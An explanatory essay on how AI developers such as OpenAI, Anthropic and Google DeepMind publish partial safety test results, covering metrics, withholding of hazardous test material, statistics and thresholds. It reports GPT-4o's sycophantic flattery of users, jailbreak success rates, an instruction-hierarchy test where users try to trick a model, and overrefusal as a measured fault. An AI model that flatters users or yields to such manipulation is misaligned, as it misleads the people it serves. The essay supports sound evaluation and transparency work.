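# Publishing part of a developer's AI safety test results: why it is done, how selection distorts it, and how to compare developers

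## What developers publish about their safety tests

Companies that build large AI models test them for harmful behaviour and dangerous abilities, mostly before release, and publish some of the results. They usually do this in a system card, a document published at or near launch that describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or a model report. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also maintained web pages about its safety tests. Publishing only some of a company's safety results is partial disclosure, and OpenAI says publicly that it does this.

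A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm. To check behaviour, testers send the model requests that it should refuse or treat with care, and count the failures. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI's card for a new version of ChatGPT's main model, includes a test of ability that uses 350 virology questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. A high score suggests that the model could help someone do harm. OpenAI compares such scores with its own thresholds, and the model scored above them on three of the four tests of laboratory skill. The company therefore kept treating the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that calls for extra safeguards. A published result can be a single score or, as with this classification, a conclusion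 based on several scores.

### From a prompt set to a score

From 2025 until August 2026, OpenAI's main measure of harmful behaviour was not_unsafe, the share of a model's answers that do not break OpenAI's content policy. The harassment score in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how OpenAI produced such figures.

Testers start from a prompt set. This one has the name Production Benchmarks, and it consists of conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. The conversations cover several languages and run over many turns, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. A second language model, the autograder, then checks that reply against the policy and labels it. The score is a simple fraction:

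not_unsafe = replies that do not break the policy ÷ all replies graded

GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment, so about 18 in every 100 graded replies broke the policy. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 0.790.

Ordinary users would see a failure rate far below 18%. OpenAI also took de-identified conversations from recent GPT-5.4 traffic, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would count as potential violations of the harassment policy. The 18% rate is roughly 300 times higher, for the same model and the same harm. Both rates can be correct, because OpenAI picked the conversations behind the 18% for their difficulty, while the lower rate comes from everyday ones. A score therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the prompt set.

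Autograders also make mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies permit. OpenAI itself judged that these were grading errors, left the score in the table and added a footnote.

A model can get a perfect not_unsafe score by refusing every request, so OpenAI has paired the measure with another, not_overrefuse, which checks that the model complied with harmless requests.

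Every score also depends on the test configuration, meaning the model version, safeguards, tools, prompts and effort settings used. In the August 2026 card, OpenAI reported running its disallowed-content tests without the live product's system-level safeguards. It ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most use happens at those settings, and ability tests at the maximum. The maximum setting is part of elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability in a test. OpenAI still treats its ability scores as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might draw out more.

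Tests also become saturated, which means that models score so high on them that the tests no longer distinguish one model from another. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models were close to perfect on its older "standard" set for disallowed content, and OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing that set and share the harder one. The measure has since changed too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its replies.

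### Tests run, recorded and published

A developer runs a test whenever it gives a set of prompts to any version of a model, including unfinished versions from training (checkpoints). It records the test if it stores the result with enough detail for someone to find and understand it later, and publishes the test if outsiders can read the result. A developer might not record every test it runs or publish every test it records. Without the full list of tests run (the denominator), an outsider who reads twenty results cannot tell whether the developer ran twenty-one tests or two hundred.

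*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, addresses this gap by asking developers whether they ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether the published results come from a version other than the one they released. It also asks them to address "file-drawer" risks, a term from the sciences for the way studies with dull or unwelcome results tend to stay in the researcher's drawer.

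Results are missing from OpenAI's system cards for different reasons. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses more parallel computation. OpenAI generally treated the GPT-5.5 safety results as strong proxies for Pro and tested Pro separately only in certain cases, so many Pro results don't exist. The same card leaves out two older image tests, on illicit behaviour and attack planning, which OpenAI said it removed because its disallowed-content tests already measure those harms. OpenAI also announced that it would stop publishing results from the standard set, which does not mean that it stopped running those tests.

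Safety tests can be first-party, run by the model's own developer, or third-party, run by anyone else. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. But the public often learns of these tests through the developer. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of an international reporting scheme for AI developers, OpenAI states that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and gives as examples the work of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve companies and found that none had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

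Independent testers don't always publish full details either. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, reported results for five models without naming them, according to *HELM Safety* (2024) from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that runs public tests of language models.

### The spring of 2025 and the Safety Evaluations Hub

Publication was patchy well before 2025. Stanford CRFM described developers' reported safety results as narrow and idiosyncratic. It cited Röttger and colleagues, who counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models as of March 2024.

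Several lapses soon followed. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, at the start of February 2025 and published its system card more than three weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, available in late March without a model card and published one in mid-April.

On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it now agreed with them and flattered them too much. Some reported that it praised them when they described killing animals. OpenAI admitted the problem on X on 28 April and on its blog on 2 May, according to *Safety evaluations hub* (이, 2025), a set of Korean seminar slides that draws on press reports. OpenAI withdrew the new version. The slides also record broader complaints that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of some models and had published no technical report for others.

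OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented the launch as a response to claims that the company did not take safety seriously. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) explained that system cards describe safety at launch, while a standing page could carry later results as well. The company hoped the hub would make the safety of its systems easier to follow over time and support community efforts towards transparency. Both explanations could be true, and the timing makes it hard to believe that the criticism played no part.

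Visitors could pick a test and compare OpenAI's models on it. The hub covered text only, in four groups:

| Group | What the testers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Asked for material that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or illicit advice, using a standard set and a harder one | not_unsafe, with not_overrefuse for harmless requests |
| Jailbreaks | Used prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, from the academic benchmark StrongReject and from human testers | For StrongReject, safety against the top 10% of attack techniques for each prompt |
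| Hallucinations | Asked factual questions without web access: SimpleQA (four thousand short questions) and PersonQA (facts about people) | Accuracy, and how often the model made things up |
| Instruction hierarchy | Gave conflicting orders in the system message, the app developer's message and the user's message | Whether the model obeyed the message with the highest priority |

*OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a tutorial that summarises the page, describes one of the instruction tests. The system sets the model up as a maths tutor that must not give away the solution, and the user then tries to trick it into doing so. The model passes if it withholds the solution.

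The hallucination group needs both accuracy and hallucination rate because a model can also decline to answer. In the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, the small model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and the older o4-mini 24%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinated on only 26% of the questions, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it declined to answer far more often. If OpenAI had published only the accuracy figures, readers would have missed the main difference between the two models, even though every figure was true.

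OpenAI said the hub showed only "a subset" of its safety evaluations, intended "to provide a snapshot". For a fuller view, it referred readers to its system cards, its research releases and its assessments under the Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling abilities that could cause severe harm). It did not give the total number of evaluations or list the ones it had left out. None of the four groups of tests measured sycophancy, the flattery and excessive agreement that had forced the GPT-4o withdrawal, although OpenAI had blogged about the problem only twelve days before the hub launched. OpenAI did publish a sycophancy score in August, in the GPT-5 system card.

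### From the hub to the Deployment Safety site

OpenAI maintained the hub for at least some months. The tutorial lists Production Benchmarks, a prompt set that OpenAI introduced after the hub's launch, among the hub's contents. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (October 2025) includes the hub among the company's transparency measures. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* still linked to the hub's address in June 2026.

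By September 2026, OpenAI's main safety page directed readers to a "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas, which records changes to the page. The new site is probably the successor to the older hub, but this is an inference, because OpenAI does not appear to have announced the older hub's end.

OpenAI says its *Deployment safety* site is meant to share how deployed models perform in evaluations, which risks the company measures and what it does to improve. The hub had a similar stated purpose, but it let readers start from a test and compare models, whereas the newer site is a library of documents, most of which cover a single launch each. It holds system cards, addenda and updates for products as different as image generators, voice models and a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Finding the right document can take some work because, for instance, the card for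 GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the one for GPT-6 Astra.

As a result, following a model's safety over time has become harder. Each card compares the new model with a few earlier ones, using their latest versions. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and prompt sets change. So a reader cannot simply compare scores across the 2025 and 2026 cards to find the trend that the hub was meant to show.

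Developers now revise system cards after publishing them. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and had added six entries to its change log by the end of the month. In one, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding a misconfiguration. A quotation from a system card therefore needs a date. OpenAI also posts a short summary, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, beside the full card, and many readers will presumably read only the summary.

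### What other developers publish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with its major releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recorded in December 2025 that the company has also committed to sharing summaries of its evaluations with the public and to informing government bodies, its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance.

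Google DeepMind publishes model cards and, for some models, a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out its rules for severe risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the report for Gemini 3 Pro. As of December 2025, the company had not committed to publishing evaluation results, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so it publishes more than it has promised.

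Meta published model cards alongside its Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August.

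## Deciding which results to publish and which to withhold

A developer can decide separately whether to publish a test's score, method and questions. It may have a good reason to withhold its virology questions but no reason to withhold the score. People can easily mistake a reason for withholding one part for a reason to withhold another, so the grounds for secrecy need checking against each part.

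### What outsiders gain from publication

People who use or study a model want to know whether it is getting safer. To judge that, they need results from the same test, run the same way on successive versions, whether the results improve or get worse. A single score from launch day is of little use. A developer that replaces a test can run the old and new tests once on the same model, so that readers can connect the two series of results.

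Publication also lets outsiders hold a developer to its claims, as long as the developer says beforehand what a score would mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Under the standard, developers state which scores would show that a model has or lacks an ability, and whether they set those levels before running the test. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, and any higher score calls for more testing. A developer that has published this rule can't present a score of 70% as reassuring.

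Many published claims are too vague for such a check. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI wrote on its hub that it used the results as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", but that doesn't tell a reader which score would have stopped a launch. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found that safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content", which no test result could contradict, without explaining how anyone had tested the model or where it had failed.

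Other developers can learn from a published failure, because their own models may share it. For this they need a description of what went wrong and under which conditions, preferably with examples, and not just a percentage. McCaslin and colleagues add that results help outsiders build safeguards and defensive technology before dangerous abilities arrive. They consider this preparation especially important for models with downloadable weights, since a developer often can't reverse the release.

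Reusing a test requires the most disclosure, because others need the questions, the grading instructions and the test configuration. It allows an independent check, which is rare. In the public database behind *Evaluation Cards*, which covers AI tests of all kinds, 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks.

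A company that publishes regularly may also push its rivals to do the same. This works only if the practice is recognisable enough for rivals to copy and customers to request, such as a report that appears with every major model and always covers the same tests. There is little evidence for this effect. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, the research centre GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt the policy's new Risk Reports. It also worried that they would use the rewrite, which changed Anthropic's earlier commitments, as an excuse to weaken their own.

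### Grounds for hiding a method or test question

The most serious reason to withhold results is information hazard, the risk that publishing true information will cause harm. For example, a biology test may contain questions and model answers that amount to instructions for making a weapon. A report can also create an attention hazard by showing would-be attackers a use of AI that they had not considered.

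The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biology tests into three tiers. The forum is an industry body, and its scheme draws on its member companies' thinking.

- The public should generally get the research question, the broad method, an example question with dangerous details removed, the main findings and the risk level with and without safeguards.
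- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, should get the detailed methods, the detailed interpretation of results and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold.
- Specific weaknesses, training data and private question sets should stay with the few parties that need them in order to act.

Even companies with an interest in secrecy treat the main findings as publishable. They also accept that a developer can show what a test is like without giving away its contents. McCaslin and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, genes and answer steps, but leave the structure of the task and state that the question is of about average difficulty. Yet *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that all the model reports it examined were weak on examples of test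 material and on detailed elicitation conditions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* likewise said methods and results were often very opaque, and judged that information hazards were unlikely to fully explain this.

In cyber tests, publishing a working attack is dangerous in the same way. Publishing the number of exercises a model solved helps an attacker much less.

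Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because later models may be trained on them and score well by having seen the answers. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, keeps some questions entirely to itself and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. It marks its tests with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help it find leaked copies. Developers receive only overall statistics, so they can't train a model to do better on particular questions. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data it keeps sealed off from them. Both organisations can still report scores without releasing the material they withhold.

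Outsiders can't spot a badly written question or a wrong answer key in a private test, so it needs an outside reviewer more than a public test does.

Privacy can justify withholding the conversations used in a test, but developers can sometimes avoid using real ones. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on a classifier that separates harmless conversations about nuclear technology from worrying ones. The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect user data, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA. FedScoop reported that the classifier was 96% accurate on more than 300 of these prompts. Developers can also publish scores from tests modelled on real use, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.5 Instant on its Production Benchmarks.

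Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to say little about training data, and OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives that reason. It may also justify withholding elicitation methods, which could show competitors how a company gets the best out of its models. The Frontier Model Forum's experts disagreed about how much detail on elicitation to publish. One compromise was to give the number of hours spent on it but leave out the technique. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold scores, since competitors can usually test a released model themselves. The reason is stronger until a model is released, because its scores could reveal the company's plans.

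### Grounds for hiding a score

Publishing a score can be dangerous when it points attackers to a weakness they can still exploit. If a report says that a certain type of attack defeats a named model's safeguards 70% of the time, attackers know where to focus their effort. The Frontier Model Forum would keep such findings private until the developer has fixed the flaw, or for a set period such as twelve months. Without the time limit, a developer could keep a result secret indefinitely by never fixing the flaw.

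Deciding what to publish is harder when a model crosses a danger threshold. Under the forum's scheme, researchers may then keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. The forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more than usual when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results contain less that anyone could misuse. This is a sensible way to limit hazards, but it would leave the public knowing least about the most dangerous models. Developers don't always withhold this much. OpenAI published the above-threshold laboratory scores in its August 2026 card, so a high score alone is not a good enough reason to withhold a biology result.

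A developer that publishes a high failure rate and then sells the product risks legal liability, because someone harmed by the product can argue that the developer knew about the failures. This is a motive for withholding results, but the public has no reason to accept it, since the results most likely to create liability are often the ones users most need. Withholding them may not protect the developer either, because courts can often order it to hand over internal documents. A contract or court order that forbids publication is a better reason to withhold results, and the developer can usually disclose that one exists.

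Staff time limits what developers can publish. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, with many teams contributing. *Evaluation Cards* describes reporting forms and checklists as burdensome and says that developers have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. But most of the work is in running the test. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their own 28-criterion standard, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. A shortage of time can justify describing a test briefly or publishing the full method later, but not leaving out a number the developer has already recorded internally.

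### The Canadian advice on selective disclosure

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers advice for developers, governments and independent testers. It appears on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), in a series of posts by an international network of government testing bodies. The post recommends maximum transparency by default, with more disclosure where a system could do more harm. At a minimum, it recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits on interpretation and any conflicts of interest.

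It then lists three kinds of material to consider withholding: data with dangerous content, findings from adversarial testing that could help an attacker, and test sets that could leak into training data. For each, it suggests an alternative to full publication. Evaluators can describe how they built and checked a dangerous dataset and perhaps add artificial examples. They can send the details of a successful jailbreak to the model's developer or a government institute, and give the public a general description. They can hold back part of a test set to guard against leaks. That part would have to be large, because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, but how large is still disputed.

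The advice also separates three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies can see more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. "Selective disclosure" here means adjusting the detail to the reader, not choosing the scores that look best. ISED says decisions to withhold typically concern a test's design, and none of its three categories would cover an ordinary but embarrassing score.

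ISED's main gap is that it doesn't ask evaluators to list the tests whose results they withhold. A developer could follow its advice closely for every test it publishes without mentioning that it ran others.

### Two objections to partial publication

Critics use the word "safetywashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for safety work that improves a company's image more than its products. They object that publishing only some test results can be worse than publishing none. Someone who would stay wary without any results may relax after seeing fifteen good scores in a document that looks like a scientific paper, even though the developer picked the fifteen. McCaslin and colleagues cite precedents from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and tobacco companies funded favourable scientists and promoted flawed research for decades. Merck obscured worrying data about its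 painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

These cases don't all favour publishing nothing. Merck's patients suffered because the company hid data, and publishing less would not have helped them. People also keep using a product when its maker publishes nothing, and may judge it by its advertising or reputation instead. A published score at least gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

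Still, the objection holds in one common situation, where a developer looks at its results, publishes the ones it likes and doesn't mention the others. That may well be worse than publishing nothing, especially for readers who don't realise that the developer has left results out. To avoid this, a developer can decide before testing which scores it will publish, and it can list every test, including those whose results it withholds. It can also write down the exceptions beforehand. For example, it could promise to publish its virology score whatever the number, unless the result exposes a weakness that it hasn't yet fixed.

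Opponents of withholding argue that anything short of full publication is indefensible. The developer profits from the model and also decides which results are too sensitive to publish, so it can apply any exception too broadly. People trust scientific claims because others can examine and repeat the work, which they can't do when part of a test is secret.

Full publication would spoil many tests and make some dangerous instructions public. Independent testers have no product to protect, but they withhold material for the same reasons. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

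The objection's best point is that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own exceptions. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give any sensitive details they omit to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. How reliable the statement is depends on what the reviewer can see. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the models' written reasoning. But it gave them only "select" test results, and a reviewer who has seen only some of the results can't vouch for the full set.

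### Twelve invented results

Suppose a company called Alder is about to release a chatbot and has twelve safety results. Before testing, it made it a rule to publish every score unless publishing it would help someone do harm or the test turned out not to work.

When Alder publishes a result in full, it gives the score, the method, the test configuration and sample questions. In a summary, it gives the score and a short description. If only outside reviewers see a result, Alder gives the public a general conclusion. When it withholds a result with notice, Alder states in the system card that the result exists, why it is holding it back and until when.

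| Invented result | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe replies to harmful requests: 4.1%, up from 2.9% for the last model | Publish in full | Users need to see the decline, and the method is harmless |
| 2. Refusals of harmless requests: 6% | Publish in full | Without it, a model that refused everything would look safe on result 1 |
| 3. Agreement with users' false statements: 12% of conversations | Publish in full | Other developers' models may have the same fault |
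| 4. Identical job applications: the model rates them 3 points lower under some ethnic groups' names | Publish in full | The only ground for secrecy is legal exposure |
| 5. Private virology questions: 58%, above a threshold of 50% set beforehand | Publish as a summary | The questions are hazardous, but the score and threshold are not |
| 6. Private hacking exercises: 14 of 40 solved | Publish as a summary | Publication would spoil the exercises and might help attackers |
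| 7. Unsafe replies in real users' conversations about self-harm: 1.8% | Publish as a summary | The conversations are private, so Alder adds artificial examples |
| 8. Unsafe replies in 14 languages: 3% to 11% | Publish as a summary | Staff need another month to document the translations, but every score is ready |
| 9. Experts' record of the steps in making a chemical weapon with which the model helped | Outside reviewers only | The details are the hazard, so the public gets the overall risk level |
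| 10. Virology scores after five ways of retraining the model to remove its safeguards | Outside reviewers only | The comparison would show attackers which way works best |
| 11. A new jailbreak: 70 successes in 100 attempts on the live product | Withhold with notice | Alder has not yet fixed the flaw |
| 12. Deceptive replies: 22%, according to a faulty autograder | Withhold with notice | Human checkers found most of the labels wrong, so the number means nothing |

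Alder's lawyers would probably object most to publishing result 4, because a rejected applicant might sue. But applicants have more at stake than Alder, and any employer that uses the chatbot could run the same test.

The reason for withholding result 12 is the easiest to abuse, since a developer can nearly always find some fault in a test that went badly. If the test still measures something, publishing the score with a footnote is better, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5's hate score. Alder's test measures nothing useful, so the company withholds the score and commits to repeating the test with a repaired grader and publishing the new score, whatever it is.

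The Frontier Model Forum would be more cautious than Alder with result 11. Under its scheme, even an anonymous statement that some model has an exploitable weakness is shared only within trusted networks. Alder publishes a notice because attackers already assume that chatbots have flaws, and they learn almost nothing new from a notice that leaves out the method.

A notice can also give too little information. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned that the US and UK safety institutes had tested a version of the model, but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". That sentence gave readers no reason for the omission and no date when they might see the results. Alder's notice could read: "We are withholding one finding about this model's safeguards while we fix the flaw. We will publish it within twelve months, whether or not the fix is complete."

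## How to report a result so that it can be interpreted

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score on a virology test, 59%. When SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had asked the models for the one correct answer to each question, while SecureBio asked for every correct answer, which is much harder. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI also used an early set of questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

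### What the developer tested, and how hard it tried

A report should identify the exact model version tested and state whether customers get the same one. OpenAI ran the hacking tests in its August 2026 card on near-final checkpoints. It disclosed this and said it had done no new training to improve hacking skill between those checkpoints and the launch. Readers need both statements, because the first alone would not tell them how much the model had changed by launch.

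Readers also need the rest of the test configuration, which they rarely get. In the database behind *Evaluation Cards*, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the database had 16.6% of these settings for the outsiders' results and none for the developers'. Some settings may have been published but not entered, since the database relies on community contributions, but if developers had published theirs prominently, it would probably contain at least some of them.

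Readers easily overlook the number of attempts a model gets. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the model gets 16 tries at each scenario and passes if it succeeds once. A model that succeeds on 5% of tries would pass such a scenario about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95^16). This rule suits a threat in which attackers can retry easily. On a different hacking test, OpenAI reports the average success rate of single attempts, because it wants to know how consistent the model is. "Pass" therefore means something different on each test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, gives a more extreme case in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

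Weak elicitation also lowers scores, and in a test of dangerous ability a low score makes the model look safe. Meta reported low scores for one of its models on some hacking tests. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a research-skills test, where METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were bad, and that there is too little public information for a systematic count.

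McCaslin and colleagues use an invented model to illustrate how much test conditions can change a score. The model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. It reaches 63.7% when it also has longer time limits and only the best of five answers is counted. They want developers to publish all such variations, along with the prompts, tools and resource limits, so that readers can judge whether a determined attacker would do better than the testers did.

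Developers should report refusals separately from wrong answers. A model that declines to answer a biology question may still be able to answer it, so counting the refusal as a failure can understate its ability. OpenAI reports two sets of scores for its test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the original scores and a set that counts every refusal as correct. The second set is probably too high, but overestimating a dangerous ability is more cautious than underestimating it.

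The report should also name the grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which language models recognised answers from their own model family and marked them more generously. If a developer uses its own model to grade answers, it should state how often human experts agreed with the grades.

### Sample size and uncertainty

A model can pass every trial of a test and still fail regularly in use. Suppose that its true failure rate is p and that it goes through n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

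(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. With none in 60, it is about 5%. Both results could be reported as "100% safe", but only the first rules out failure rates between about 1% and 5%. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. These limits also assume that the trials are independent. Thirty harmful requests, each worded ten ways, make 300 prompts but provide much less information than 300 separate requests would.

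When a test has few questions, it is also hard to tell whether a model that scores near a threshold is really above it. OpenAI's test of hands-on laboratory knowledge has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two models in the August card, scored 82.97% with refusals counted as correct. If the 60 questions are a sample of all those that OpenAI might have asked, the margin of error is between nine and ten points either way, so the model's real level could easily be below the threshold. Running the same questions again would average out random variation in the model's answers, but not the error that comes from having only 60 questions. This is why McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of questions and the number of runs, as well as a confidence interval.

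Readers can miss how uncertain a score is when a report omits the number of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a table of disallowed-content scores that marks statistically significant changes from the previous model with an asterisk but doesn't give the size of each prompt set. For the extremism category, readers can work out a maximum size. GPT-5.3 Instant scored a perfect 1.000 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.943, with no asterisk. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the conversations where one model passed and the other failed, and tests whether chance could explain the imbalance. Here the newer model failed in all of those conversations, because the older one never failed. Six failures would have been enough for significance at the usual 5% level, so GPT-5.5 Instant failed at most five times. Its failure rate was 5.7%, and five failures are 5.7% of 88 conversations.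 If OpenAI used the 5% level and graded one reply per conversation, the set therefore held no more than about 88 conversations, and even a perfect score on it would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%.

OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as "comparable" to its predecessor wherever it found no significant difference. That is too generous, because the failure rate for hate rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the test was too small to show whether the rise was real. "We could not tell" would be more accurate. A significant difference can also arise by chance. If none of the table's eight categories had really changed, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one asterisk marking a significant difference (1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%), assuming independent categories.

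### Baselines and thresholds

GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model in the August card, scored 44% on a test of correcting published laboratory protocols. OpenAI's figure for strong human experts is 54%, and without it few readers could tell whether 44% is good. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added human scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

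The paper points out a weakness in this comparison. On the virology test, the human experts had to find every correct answer, while the model had to find only one. So a baseline needs as full a description as the model's score, including who the people were, how many took part, and whether they took the same test as the model under the same conditions.

Human baselines are often unreliable because experts are expensive, so few are tested. OpenAI's August card sets one threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 scientists, so that threshold depends largely on two or three people's results. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62%, with a confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a model that scored 60% or 65% would be indistinguishable from those experts.

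A threshold is most useful if the developer sets it before running the test, since a developer that already knows the score can choose a threshold that suits it. Readers can check this only if the report gives the date the threshold was set or the developer published it earlier. They should also check whether the threshold has changed between reports. In May 2026, OpenAI compared its models' virology scores with 22.1%, which it called the median expert score. In August it called the same figure the mean and used 31%, close to the 80th percentile, as its threshold. Both of the August models scored above 31%, so the choice didn't affect their classification. But a model that scored 27% would beat the median expert in the May comparison and fall below the August threshold. OpenAI also changed its description of the 54% figure on the protocol test from a "consensus" of experts to the 80th percentile.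 Those are different quantities, and the August card doesn't explain the change.

### From the score to the safety claim

A report can state all of this and still not explain why the score means that the model is safe to release. This is Stein-Perlman's main criticism of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published about their spring 2025 models. He found that a model's scores often seemed to suggest that it was not safe.

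OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which placed o3 just under its High threshold. Yet o3 had done well on one of four biology tests, which OpenAI noted was close to saturation, and had matched or beaten human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why those results put o3 below the threshold, or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" get a user through the key stages of making a weapon, and supported this with six multiple-choice tests and no human comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its decision depended on. It also stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, the model it had put under stricter safeguards, but a model weaker than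 Opus 4 can still be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman thinks the Meta model with the badly elicited hacking scores was harmless, but that Meta hadn't shown it. He thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

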